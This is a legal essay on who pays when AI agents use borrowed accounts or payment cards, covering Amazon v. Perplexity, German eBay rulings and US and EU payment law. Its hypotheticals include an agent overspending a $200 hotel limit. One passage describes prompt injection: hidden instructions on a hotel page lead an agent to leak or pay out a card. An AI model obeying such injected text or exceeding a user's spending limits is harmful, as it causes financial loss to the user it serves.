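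The distinction may be hard to maintain in court. Suppose an expert testifies that nobody could have predicted what the model did. This would support the forbidden defence that the AI acted by itself, but it is also evidence about foreseeability, which the law allows. Defendants will probably present it as evidence about foreseeability.

A claim that requires proof of the user's knowledge also remains difficult. A user accused of deceit can presumably still argue that she didn't know about the false statement, because the victim has to prove that she did.

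### When the provider answers

A provider may have to pay if it designed its agent badly, failed to warn users about a known danger or broke its contract with them. But American courts often reject product-liability claims when the victim has lost only money, and the provider's terms may limit what its customers can recover.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will make some claims easier. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers can't use contract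 terms to escape liability under the directive.

The directive covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss. It is meant for products like a household robot that injures a child, rather than an agent that takes $4,000 for a nonexistent camera. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so victims may have no claim under it against the makers of a freely downloadable model.

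### Amazon v. Perplexity

In Amazon v. Perplexity, the agent did roughly what its users wanted, but Amazon objected. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional Assistant that can shop inside a customer's Amazon account.

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how Perplexity's Assistant works. When the user asks it to find something, it sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser on the user's own computer then requests pages from Amazon. According to the evidence before the appeals court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

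Amazon wanted AI agents in its store to identify themselves, and told Perplexity that Comet's agent was not welcome. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that evaded it. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of putting customers' data at risk and complained that Comet made shopping worse, for instance by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery.

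Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and thereby obtained information. Amazon also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Breaking the CFAA can also be a crime.

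In March 2026, the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept Comet's agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The appeals court put the order on hold about a week later.

### Why the user's permission may not be enough

The trial judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Power Ventures ran a website that let people manage several social media accounts in one place. Facebook users gave it their login details, and it caused promotional messages to be sent through Facebook. Facebook sent Power Ventures a letter telling it to stop, but it carried on. The court held that its access after the letter was unauthorised, even though the users had consented.

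The judges compared this to a bank customer lending a friend the key to her safe deposit box. If the friend arrives with a shotgun and the bank throws him out, having the key doesn't entitle him to return. The customer can let him open her box, but he still needs the bank's permission to enter the building. A website's users have similar control over their accounts, while the company controls the servers.

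Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explained that the trial judge's ruling extended this principle to AI agents. In *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy objected that the judge had ignored the new questions in the case, such as whether the agent was more like a browser or a human assistant using delegated credentials, and whether agency law mattered.

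On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win because Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. "Whoever" means a person, and the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user accessed the computers, with the Assistant's help. Both of Amazon's claims failed for this reason.

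The court also worried that, under Amazon's theory, people might commit a crime simply by using an AI browser. It added that courts should read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the court's conclusion that users operate the tool.

*Power Ventures* remains good law. The judges distinguished it partly because the earlier court had assumed that Power Ventures itself was accessing Facebook and had focused on whether it had permission. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) therefore warns developers that product design matters. A provider whose own servers contact the website could still lose. That might include the provider of an agent that runs in a remote browser such as Browserbase's, even if the user gives it the same instructions as a Comet user.

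The decision also leaves the user exposed, because if Perplexity isn't the one accessing Amazon, its customer is. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), blog host Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue those customers. The judges did not decide that, but they noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does.

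Goldman says websites need to keep out hostile visitors, but if every site can write its own ban into its terms, ordinary people may break contracts they have never read. Losing a contract claim can be expensive. Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, which successfully resisted LinkedIn's CFAA arguments over collecting public data. A trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

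On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the dispute went back to the trial court. In an amended complaint filed on 21 September, Amazon relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The ruling depended on how Comet communicates with Amazon, so new evidence about that could change the result.

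The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the agent can use stored passwords without seeing them. Amazon told shoppers in a notice that an unauthorised agent's access violated its conditions, "to which our customers have agreed". That wording makes the customer's agreement central to the dispute, although Amazon is suing Perplexity.

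### Dana's sale under US law

Suppose Dana and the buyer both live in California.

In version A, Dana would probably have to refund the buyer. Her agent could form a contract without her knowledge, and UETA would normally treat its acts as hers. She can argue that she authorised it to sell only things from her flat, but the buyer saw a listing from her verified account and could not have known about that limit. If she learns what the $4,000 was for and keeps it, she may ratify the sale. Even without ratification, a court could order her to return money she has no right to.

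A deceit claim against her would fail because she didn't know the listing was false. In a negligence claim, AB 316 would stop her from arguing that the agent acted by itself, but she could still argue that she chose a reputable product and had no reason to expect an invented camera. If the marketplace bans AI agents, it could close her account for breaking its terms. Her own claim against the provider would depend largely on the contract she accepted.

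Version B is harder because the account holder and the person directing the agent are different people. The judges in *Amazon v. Perplexity* could refer to "the user" because a Comet customer filled both roles. On their reasoning, the stranger who directs the agent is probably the one accessing the marketplace. Dana's consent might protect the stranger at first, but under *Power Ventures* that protection would end once the marketplace told the stranger to stay out.

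The agent is also the stranger's tool, so UETA doesn't clearly attribute the sale to Dana. The buyer would have to argue that Dana, by renting out her credential, led people to believe she stood behind whatever the account sold. To hold her liable for helping with the fraud, the buyer would need to show that she breached a duty of her own or knew the stranger was cheating people, and a vague suspicion might not count as knowledge.

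In version C, Dana gave nobody authority, so the buyer has little recourse under agency law unless her carelessness led the buyer to think the sale was hers. Under UETA, the buyer must prove that the listing was Dana's act. The login record will help the buyer, and Dana may need to show that she was somewhere else at the time. She should return the $4,000 promptly, because keeping it would make her denial harder to believe.

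## Borrowed eBay accounts: two German rulings that point different ways

German courts dealt with borrowed accounts long before anyone could lend one to an AI agent. In two eBay cases, an account holder said their partner had used the account without asking. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH), Germany's highest court for civil and criminal cases, ruled in 2009 that a husband might have to answer for his wife's listing as if he had posted it himself. In 2011 it ruled that a woman owed nothing to a man who had bid on goods her fiancé listed.

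### A bar with a starting price of one euro

The later case, the BGH's *Vertragliche Haftung für unbefugte Nutzung eines eBay-Mitgliedskontos* (2011), began on 3 March 2008, when someone used the woman's password-protected account to offer the complete second-hand furnishings of a bar and bistro at a starting price of €1. The next day a man entered a maximum bid of €1,000. A day later the seller withdrew the listing, more than a week before the auction was due to end.

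The man was the highest bidder at that point, and he argued that he had a contract. He valued the furnishings at €33,820, subtracted the €1,000 he would have paid, and sued the woman for the remaining €32,820.

The woman said that her fiancé, whom she later married, had come across her login details by chance and posted the listing without her knowledge while she was staying with her mother. The bidder offered no evidence that she had posted it herself. The only issue left for the BGH was whether the fiancé's act counted as hers.

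### Acting under another's name

She argued, among other things, that the fiancé had plainly been selling on his own behalf, since the listing gave his email address and mobile number. If so, any contract was with him.

*Grundsatzentscheidungen des BGH* (Kunz, 2019), a set of lecture slides, explains the distinction with two hotel bookings. In the first, Mr Müller books a room as "Mr Schulze". The hotel doesn't care what he is called, so its contract is with Müller. In the second, he books at a full hotel under the name of Til Schweiger, a German film star, and the hotelier has an extra room prepared. This hotelier wanted to deal with Schweiger in particular, and is mistaken about the guest's identity, not just his name.

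The BGH thought eBay was like the second hotel. Bidders go by the name and address registered for the account. A phone number in the listing only tells them how to get in touch, so the bidder had reason to think the woman was the seller. In such cases German courts apply the rules of agency by analogy, even though the person using the name never meant to represent anyone. The woman was therefore bound only if she had authorised the sale, approved it afterwards, or created one of two kinds of apparent authority.

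*Tolerated authority* (Duldungsvollmacht) arises when someone knowingly lets another person act as their representative, and the other party reasonably concludes that the representative has authority. It did not apply because the woman didn't know what her fiancé was doing.

*Apparent authority* (Anscheinsvollmacht) covers people who don't know that someone is acting in their name, but who could have found out and prevented it with proper care. Unlike its common-law namesake, it normally requires the conduct to have gone on for some time or happened repeatedly. The other party must also have been entitled to assume that the person knew and approved. The BGH rejected apparent authority because the woman had no reason to expect her fiancé to use the account while she was away, and because he had never used it before, so she had done nothing on which the bidder could rely.

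### What the password proved

The bidder's best argument was that repetition should not be required when someone uses an eBay login. Members may not transfer their accounts and must keep their passwords secret, so a bidder who sees a member's name has good reason to think the member is behind the listing.

The BGH accepted that login details help to identify people. But it pointed to the many ways of stealing them, and held that internet security, both in 2008 and at the time of the judgment, was too weak to support a reliable conclusion that only an account's holder was using it.

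The bidder also argued that the woman had failed to protect her login. The judges replied that, under the German Civil Code, the risk that a representative has no authority falls on the other party. Carelessness alone does not move that risk to the account holder. Section 179 of the Code instead gives the other party a claim against the person who acted without authority, in this case the fiancé, whose phone number was in the listing. A bidder who cannot identify that person has the same claim in theory but cannot enforce it.

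Finally, the bidder relied on eBay's terms, which every member had to accept and which made members liable in principle for "all activities" through their accounts. The BGH held that members made this promise to eBay, not to other members. It did not decide whether such a clause could ever be meant to benefit other members, because this one would have been invalid anyway. Read literally, it would make members liable to any number of strangers, even for misuse they neither knew about nor could have prevented, and German law does not allow standard terms to be that one-sided. At most, eBay could use the clause to recover its own losses.

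The same reasoning probably limits newer clauses about AI. According to AI-Radar's *eBay bans automated shopping via AI*, eBay changed its user agreement, effective 20 February 2026, to ban AI agents from buying without prior permission. A member who uses an agent in breach of the ban may lose the account, but a seller left with an unwanted bid would have trouble suing the member for breaking a promise made to eBay.

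### The "Halzband" ruling

Two years earlier, another panel of BGH judges had taken careless handling of a login much more seriously. In June 2003 someone used a man's eBay account to offer a "Halzband (Cartier Art)", misspelt German for "Cartier-style necklace". The companies behind Cartier sued him for trade mark and copyright infringement and unfair competition. They wanted him to stop, to disclose information and to accept liability for damages. He said that his wife had used the account to sell some of her own things without telling him.

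Two lower courts dismissed the claim because the account holder had not known about the listing. The BGH disagreed, according to its press release, which the lawyer Schutt reproduces in *Haftung des Inhabers eines eBay-Accounts*. It held that the man could not be an accomplice, since he did not intend to infringe anything. But if his wife got hold of the login because he had not properly secured it, he had to be treated as though he had acted himself.

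The judges reasoned that he had created a danger that other people would not know who had acted through the account, or whom to pursue if that person broke a contract or infringed their rights. This reasoning fits AI agents well, because anyone who lets an agent use a human login creates the same uncertainty, even if the agent never does anything wrong. Schutt concluded that people should not let others use their accounts, or should at least choose someone trustworthy and keep some control.

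The mention of contracts makes the later ruling harder to justify. If an account holder's carelessness makes it unclear whom to sue for a broken contract, the bidder seems to have as good a complaint as Cartier did.

### Why the court separated contract from tort

In 2011 the BGH confined the Halzband rule to tort. A trade mark is an "absolute" right, which everybody has to respect, and tort law puts the protection of such rights ahead of the infringer's interests. But in contract law, judges weigh both sides' interests, and the account holder is bound by a statement she did not make only if the other party deserves more protection than she does. A bidder deserves that protection only if he was entitled to assume that she knew and approved of what was being done in her name.

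The distinction makes some sense, because Cartier never chose to deal with the man's account, whereas the bidder in the bar case chose to make an offer to someone he had never met. The remedies also differ. The bidder wanted the €32,820 profit he would have made on an extraordinarily cheap purchase, not money he had lost, and the woman would have had to pay it herself. A buyer who has already paid $4,000 for a camera is a more sympathetic claimant, but the rule on attributing the seller's statement is the same for both.

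### The case against the 2011 ruling

In *Die rechtsgeschäftliche Haftung für den Accountmissbrauch im Internet*, a book based on his doctoral thesis, Schneider (2015) agrees that using someone's account is acting under their name. His main objection is that apparent authority is the wrong test, because someone who buys from a borrowed account is trusting the seller's identity, not a representative's authority.

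Repeated use therefore can't serve the purpose the BGH intends. A buyer can't see whether the fiancé has used the account once or fifty times, since every listing carries the woman's name. Faust, another legal scholar, called the requirement of repeated use entirely beside the point, while others, including Klein and Rieder, would keep it.

Schneider also thinks the judges were too pessimistic about passwords, because most people lack the skill to steal one. If a login proves nothing, anyone who regrets a deal can claim that someone else made it. The Halzband judges themselves said that login details identify a person far better than headed notepaper does, because everyone knows that notepaper is easy to copy. Schneider can't see why a login should be enough to make its holder liable to Cartier but not to a buyer.

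He is more moderate about eBay's clause. He agrees that it could not directly bind one member to another, but all members know that the others have accepted it, and he thinks this should affect how they interpret each other's listings. He compares eBay to the wine auction in the Trier textbook case, where a man who raises his hand to greet a friend makes a bid because a raised hand means a bid there.

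Schneider proposes a separate rule for accounts in place of apparent authority. The buyer must have relied in good faith on an account that was secure enough to justify trust, and the holder must have been at fault in letting someone else use it. Whether an account is secure enough depends on how far people expect its users to keep the login secret, what kind of password it requires, and how well the platform protects its data. He thought eBay and Amazon accounts would normally qualify. A holder would be at fault if, for instance, she wrote her password down next to the computer or saved it in a browser that other people use. If the conditions are met, she has to perform the contract as if she had made it.

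That result is strict, and some of the scholars he discusses would not go that far. Herresthal would make an account holder who was merely careless pay only for losses the other party suffered by relying on the deal. The man who bid on the bar might then have recovered almost nothing, while Dana's buyer would get back the $4,000. This seems a sensible compromise, although Schneider objects that a court can't consistently hold someone responsible for an appearance and then refuse to treat the appearance as true.

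Schneider's rule might not have changed the outcome in 2011 either. Nobody established how the fiancé learned the password, and Schneider accepts that a person may have no reason to expect misuse by someone in their household.

He found a better model in a 2006 BGH decision about collect calls, where the person who answers pays for the call. The judges admitted that the usual tests for apparent authority did not suit calls made by pressing buttons on a telephone. They described the business as almost completely automated, anonymous and mass-scale. Telecoms rules already made subscribers pay for other people's use of their line unless they could show that they were not responsible for it. A marketplace full of AI agents fits the judges' description at least as well as collect calls did, and a court that wanted to hold lenders to account could build on this decision.

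### After 2011

In OLG Bremen (2012), an appeal court ruled the other way. A man offered a custom Harley-Davidson on eBay, and the auction ended with a €34,000 bid from the defendant's account. The defendant denied making the bid and named someone who he said must have hacked him. The seller then sold the motorcycle for €14,000 and sued for the €20,000 difference.

The judges announced that they intended to dismiss the seller's appeal as hopeless. He wanted them to presume that a bid from a password-protected account came from its holder, or at least had the holder's consent. German courts allow such an inference when events follow a typical course, but the Bremen judges, citing the BGH on weak security, held that a password did not justify it. The seller therefore had to prove who had made the bid, and he could not. Even proof that the defendant had been careless with his login would not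 have been enough.

These disputes still come up. Kannowski and Markowetz (2026), in *Handeln unter fremdem Namen und Rechtsscheinvollmacht*, comment on a September 2025 ruling by a regional court in Karlsruhe about acting under another's name. Login security has improved considerably since the Harley auction. The BGH's 2011 remark about security described the internet of that time, so a court could accept its reasoning and still reach a different result for a credential that is much harder to steal. Müller-Brockhausen, one of the scholars Schneider discusses, would already trust an account that requires two separate proofs of identity, but not one that requires only a password.

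### Dana's sale under German law

In version A, where Dana's own agent lists the camera, the two rulings matter less because no other person has used her account. The German lawyers Schreiber and Espildora Schaepe (2026) write in HÄRTING's *When AI agents and agentic AI go shopping* that the law attributes an AI's statements to the person or company using it. They think a user could probably withdraw if a technical error garbled what she meant to say, but not just because she would rather have said something else. Dana could argue that the invented camera was a technical error. Even if she succeeded and cancelled the contract, German law would generally require her to compensate the buyer for relying on it, so the buyer should still get the $4,000 back.

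Version B is worse for Dana in Germany than in California. Schneider thinks a person who willingly hands over their login almost always consents, at least by implication, to its use. The stranger would then have real authority to sell in Dana's name, and the buyer would have a contract with her. The buyer could also argue tolerated authority, since Dana knew that someone was trading as her. German courts generally look for repeated conduct here too, according to Universität Heidelberg's *Ergänzungen zur Sitzung am 13.11.2019* (2019), a handout for law students. But the handout adds that where judges did not require repetition, there was probably implied authority anyway.

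Dana would answer that she never agreed to fraud. This may help her against the stranger, but it is a weak answer to a buyer who could not have known what the two had agreed. An Austrian decision published by JUSLINE suggests she might get little sympathy. A man accused over an animal pelt offered on eBay said he had given his login to someone else, who posted the listing. The decision faulted him for sharing the login, since bidders could see only the person named on the account and he had promised eBay to keep his password secret.

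Version C closely resembles the bar case, especially if the culprit is a relative who knows Dana's PIN. The buyer can't enforce the sale against her, even if she left the PIN on a note beside her laptop. She would still have to return any of the $4,000 left in her account.

But if the relative had advertised a counterfeit under a famous camera maker's trade mark, the manufacturer could use the Halzband ruling against Dana because of that note. The buyer would still have no contract with her. If a thief had copied the session secret from her laptop through no fault of hers, the manufacturer would have no claim against her under that ruling.

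### An agent that trades every day

The BGH was looking for *unauthorised* use of some duration and frequency, which the fiancé's single listing lacked. An agent can post listings around the clock for months, but only unauthorised ones would count. If Dana's agent sells fifty pieces of furniture on her instructions, this doesn't show that she tolerates unauthorised sales.

An exam problem from Universität Trier raises a similar difficulty. A woman without a computer repeatedly asks a friend to make small purchases for her through an eBay account, and she pays for each of them. Someone then uses the account to place a bid that she denies making, and students have to decide whether she is bound by the bid if the friend placed it. Her record of paying would reassure any seller, but the seller couldn't tell from it who was using the account.

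The buyer's position is stronger if a stranger's agent has been listing goods that don't exist under Dana's name for two months while sale notices and complaints pile up in her inbox. She could have found out and stopped it, so she has been careless in the way apparent authority requires. But the buyer must also have relied on the earlier listings, and this buyer has probably never seen them. A court that counted them anyway would be punishing Dana for ignoring her inbox rather than protecting anything the buyer relied on. There may be good reasons to do that, but they are closer to the reasoning in Halzband.

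Open delegation would suit the doctrine better. If the marketplace shows that an AI agent is acting for Dana, the buyer knows they are dealing with her representative and not with her. A buyer who has received the goods in all ten of their past purchases from the agent then has an ordinary reason to believe that Dana approves of what it does.

### Would an iris scan have changed the result?

Schneider expected biometric checks to strengthen the case for holding account holders liable. An iris is harder to find by chance than a password. If Dana had to look into a scanner before every listing, a court could hardly repeat that security was too weak to show who was using the account, and her fiancé could not have sold the bar while she was at her mother's.

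With AgentKit, however, the iris scan happens only at enrolment, and after that a thief needs only the wallet key. So the 2011 argument about stolen passwords still applies to version C.

A stronger credential would make more difference in version B. Under Schneider's rule, it is enough that nobody could have posted the listing without the holder's knowledge and consent, even if the buyer doesn't believe she posted it herself. When Dana passes a face check to approve the stranger's wallet, she gives good evidence of consent, although she may not know what the wallet is for.

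AgentKit's anonymity creates another obstacle. The woman in the bar case risked liability because bidders could look up her name and address and thought they were dealing with her. A buyer who sees only proof that some unique human backs the seller has no particular person in mind. This resembles Mr Müller's booking as "Mr Schulze", where the contract is with whoever turns up. A German court might then decide that the buyer had contracted with the stranger running the agent, not with Dana.

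## Lent payment cards: who bears the loss and when it stops

The German eBay cases were about who had made a promise. When money leaves an account, the dispute is usually between the customer and the bank over who bears the loss. For debit cards in the United States, that depends mainly on whether the customer willingly gave someone else access. If she did, she is liable for that person's transactions until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission.

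### Handing over a debit card

Regulation E contains the detailed rules for the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. It covers debit cards, online transfers and most other electronic payments from a consumer's account. Under *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a transfer is "unauthorized" only if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The bank bears most of the loss from an unauthorized transfer.

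A large exception applies to a consumer who "furnished" the access device to the person who made the transfer. An access device is a card, code or other means of getting into the account.

Suppose Dana gives her brother Tom her debit card and PIN to buy $50 of groceries, and he withdraws $600 for himself. He had no permission to take the money, but under the official commentary Dana is "fully liable" because she gave him the card. Her liability for further withdrawals ends when she notifies the bank that Tom may no longer make them. Telling the bank that he has a $50 limit doesn't appear to be enough.

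*§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, in the online federal code (eCFR), lets Dana notify the bank by phone, in writing or at a branch. Her notice counts once she has taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, even if the right employee never hears about it.

The rule is hard on people who trust the wrong relative, but there is a good reason for it. The bank can't know what Dana told Tom. If it had to refund her whenever he exceeded her instructions, they could share the $600 and then ask the bank to refund it.

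### What a thief can cost

If a thief takes the card instead, Dana's liability depends on how quickly she reports it:

- If she tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss or theft, she owes at most $50.
- If she takes longer, she owes at most $500.
- If an unauthorised transfer appears on a statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days, there is no limit on what she may owe for transfers after that period. The bank must show that an earlier report would have prevented them.

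The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* gives an example. A woman learns on Monday that someone has stolen her card, but reports it only on Friday. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. She owes $50 of the $100 and $450 of the $600. If the thief had taken $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, she would owe only $150.

Carelessness doesn't raise these limits on a cardholder's liability, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. By contrast, German judges decided in the Halzband case that failing to secure a login could make its owner liable for someone else's trade mark infringement.

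A person who gives her details to a con artist is also protected. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, someone who reads out a security code to a caller posing as her bank has not furnished an access device. The bank's contract cannot take this protection away. Dana is therefore much better protected if a stranger tricks her into sharing her details than if a brother she trusts misuses a card she lent him.

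### The pilot's fuel card

Credit cards come under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z. The CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The cardholder owes nothing for an unauthorised online purchase made with just the card number and other details printed on the card. But use is authorised if the user had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", so what the merchant reasonably believed can matter.

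The Second Circuit's *Towers World Airways Inc. v. PHH Aviation Systems Inc.* (1991) shows how expensive apparent authority can be. In 1988 Towers received a PHH credit card to buy fuel and other supplies for a corporate jet, and gave it to the chief pilot. Towers said he was to use it only for its own flights. He also charged about $89,000 of fuel for charter flights, though another company had agreed to pay for that fuel.

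Towers argued that it owed no more than $50, but the appeals court made it pay the full amount. The judges didn't need to resolve conflicting testimony about the pilot's instructions, because he had apparent authority. Companies in the industry customarily gave such cards to pilots, this one bore the jet's registration number, and the fuel sellers had no reason to care who the passengers were.

Towers also claimed PHH had known about the limit. The judges thought it "totally unrealistic" to make a card issuer pass on each customer's private limits to numerous merchants. Towers could have taken the card back or cancelled it.

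The official commentary on Regulation Z, like its counterpart for debit cards, lets a cardholder end her liability by notifying the issuer that a particular person may no longer use the card. This is compatible with *Towers* if withdrawing permission is different from limiting it. Earlier courts had disagreed about whether notifying the issuer ended the cardholder's liability at all.

### Gross negligence in Europe

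European law gives more weight to how the customer behaved. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since 2018, a customer generally bears at most €50 of the loss from an unauthorised payment made with a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or login. She bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently, or if she intentionally or through gross negligence breached her duty to protect her credentials. The United Kingdom has kept the same test, with a £35 limit.

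Gross negligence means a significant degree of carelessness, beyond an ordinary mistake. The directive's example is keeping a PIN beside the card where others can easily find it, which would not affect the customer's liability under Regulation E. Unless she acted fraudulently, the customer bears no further loss once she has notified the bank, and she is also protected if the bank failed to require strong authentication, such as a fingerprint on a registered phone.

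Customers who lend a login to an AI agent may well be committing an intentional breach, because banks' terms usually require them to keep the login secret. They are better protected if the agent's provider is a licensed payment initiation service, which the directive allows them to use. If that provider is responsible for an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer and can recover the money from the provider.

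The EU is about to replace these rules with a Payment Services Regulation. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee backed the text on 1 December. The final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Most of the new rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force (Clifford Chance, *Impact of PSD3*, 2026), so they can't apply before autumn 2028.

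The regulation would make banks refund customers tricked by fraudsters posing as the bank, subject to conditions. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* explains that the regulation also links refunds to a bank's failure to monitor transactions. That could eventually help a customer whose agent suddenly spends twenty times the usual amount.

### Dana's agent and the $200 limit

Dana gives her AI agent her card details and tells it to spend no more than $200 on a hotel. On Monday it makes a $1,000 booking in the wrong city, which Dana notices that evening. On Thursday it makes another booking for $3,000. Neither booking is refundable, and Dana uses neither.

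The table shows what Dana would probably have to pay. For comparison, the last two rows assume that a thief stole the details and made the same payments, and that she learned of the theft on Monday. The bank bears the rest, although it may recover some from the merchant.

| Who spent the money, and when Dana told the bank | US debit card | US credit card | EU, same sums in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
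| Agent; Friday | $4,000 | $4,000 | €4,000 |
| Agent; Tuesday | $1,000 | $1,000 | €1,000 |
| Thief; Friday | $500 | $0 | €50, or €4,000 if grossly negligent |
| Thief; Tuesday | $50 | $0 | €50, or €1,000 if grossly negligent |

The first two rows depend on US courts treating a lent agent like a lent card. For the credit card, they also depend on the agent having had apparent authority. If it didn't, Dana would owe nothing, because the agent used only her card details online. The European figures apply only if Dana authorised the payments or intentionally broke her duty to protect the credentials. Otherwise she would owe at most €50.

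Telling the bank on Tuesday saves Dana $3,000 only because the agent didn't make the second booking until Thursday. It could have made both within a minute. Ending a cardholder's liability when she notifies the bank is reasonable if the borrower is a person who has to go to a shop, but it gives her little protection against software that can spend the money before she looks at her phone.

### If a web page misled the agent

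A malicious hotel page might contain hidden instructions aimed at AI agents that visit it, an attack known as prompt injection. If Dana's agent follows them and sends her card number to a criminal who spends $4,000, she has a good claim to the protection in the thief rows, because she never gave the criminal her card. The CFPB regards a transfer as unauthorised when a hacker steals a consumer's details from a company she had trusted with them, and the same reasoning should apply here.

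Her claim is weaker if the agent makes the payment itself. The Regulation E commentary covers someone who "obtained the access device" by fraud, but this criminal never had it. The bank would say that the agent was cheated, just as Tom might be while he had Dana's card. If the bank is right, she would bear the full $4,000 until she gave notice.

Dana could compare the attack to a hacked phone instead. The CFPB also treats a payment as unauthorised when a criminal breaks into a consumer's phone and pays with her mobile wallet. The comparison is quite good if hidden commands took over the agent, but much less convincing if the page advertised a hotel that didn't exist and the agent treated the advert as genuine.

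A credit card would improve her chances, because the commentary on Regulation Z also covers a person who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. She could argue that the criminal made the payment through her agent. In Europe, the planned refund for victims of bank impersonation wouldn't help her, since the page was posing as a hotel.

### Can Dana "furnish" her card to software?

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. Dana might therefore argue that she never furnished her card to a "person" and that the exception doesn't apply.

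The argument could backfire, because a transfer is unauthorised only if "a person other than the consumer" initiated it. If the agent is just Dana's tool, as the judges in *Amazon v. Perplexity* viewed Comet's Assistant, then Dana made the payment herself and the bank does not have to refund it. Read literally, the rule would leave her worse off than if she had lent the card to Tom, because even telling the bank to stop would not make the agent's next payment unauthorised.

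It makes more sense to treat the provider as the person, at least if it stores Dana's card details and sends the payments. She would then have furnished the card to a company, and could end its authority by notifying the bank. This reading works less well for an agent that runs entirely on her own laptop.

Lawyers disagree about how settled the law is. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) considers it largely settled. The law firm sees no difference between giving a login to an AI agent and giving it to a person, and says the customer bears the losses until she notifies the bank, unless the bank broke its own security rules. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that AI agents could dramatically increase what banks have to pay. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) treats the question as open for both debit and credit cards. Goodwin's view seems closest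 to the purpose of the exception when the agent has only overspent, but a hijacked agent is a harder case.

Under that view, Dana's remaining option is a claim against the provider. People at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue one over a small sum.

Regulators have done little to resolve the question. Chargeflow, which sells tools for handling payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. It also reported that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that this was not the time for new laws on agents, but warned companies not to use agents to avoid blame. In August, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) urged members of Congress to preserve existing protections and monitor how they apply to agents.

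At a House hearing on 2 December, lawmakers asked who should pay when an agent exceeds its authority. FIS, a payments technology company, told them to look to existing payment rules, according to PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026). For a debit card, those rules may well leave Dana with the loss.

Card networks can protect cardholders more than the law requires. The major US networks promise that cardholders won't have to pay for unauthorised transactions, but this doesn't help if an agent's purchase counts as authorised. American Express has also committed to covering mistaken purchases by registered AI agents, according to Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?*. The Consumer Bankers Association suggests that other private rules could fill the gap, but warns that agents looking for lower costs may choose new payment systems with fewer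 protections, such as stablecoins.

### Would a signed spending limit help?

Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses two signed approvals, an Intent Mandate that records what the user wants and a Cart Mandate that covers a particular purchase. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains that these mandates help prevent malicious instructions from changing a transaction, but that they are private technical rules, not consumer protection law.

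A signed mandate could change who bears the loss on a lent credit card, because it can automatically show every merchant the cardholder's private limits. The judges in *Towers* thought it unrealistic for an issuer to do this. Once the hotel can read the $200 limit, apparent authority would be hard to establish, and Dana might owe nothing.

Regulation E is less favourable to Dana, because she is liable when a borrower exceeds his authority, even if she can prove what the limit was. A mandate would be more useful if the bank enforced it by refusing payments that exceed it. Dana could also give the agent a separate card with a $200 spending limit. If the agent used her main card instead, she could argue that she had never furnished it.

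A spending limit doesn't ensure that the agent uses the money well. A fraudulent hotel could charge $190 and stay within the mandate. The signature would then help the bank show that Dana had authorised the payment.

### Renting out an account

Dana has a much weaker case if she rents her bank login to a stranger, because the borrower is clearly a person. Even if the stranger passes the login to an AI agent, Dana will probably bear the losses from her account until she notifies the bank. Renting out the login can also be a crime in some countries.

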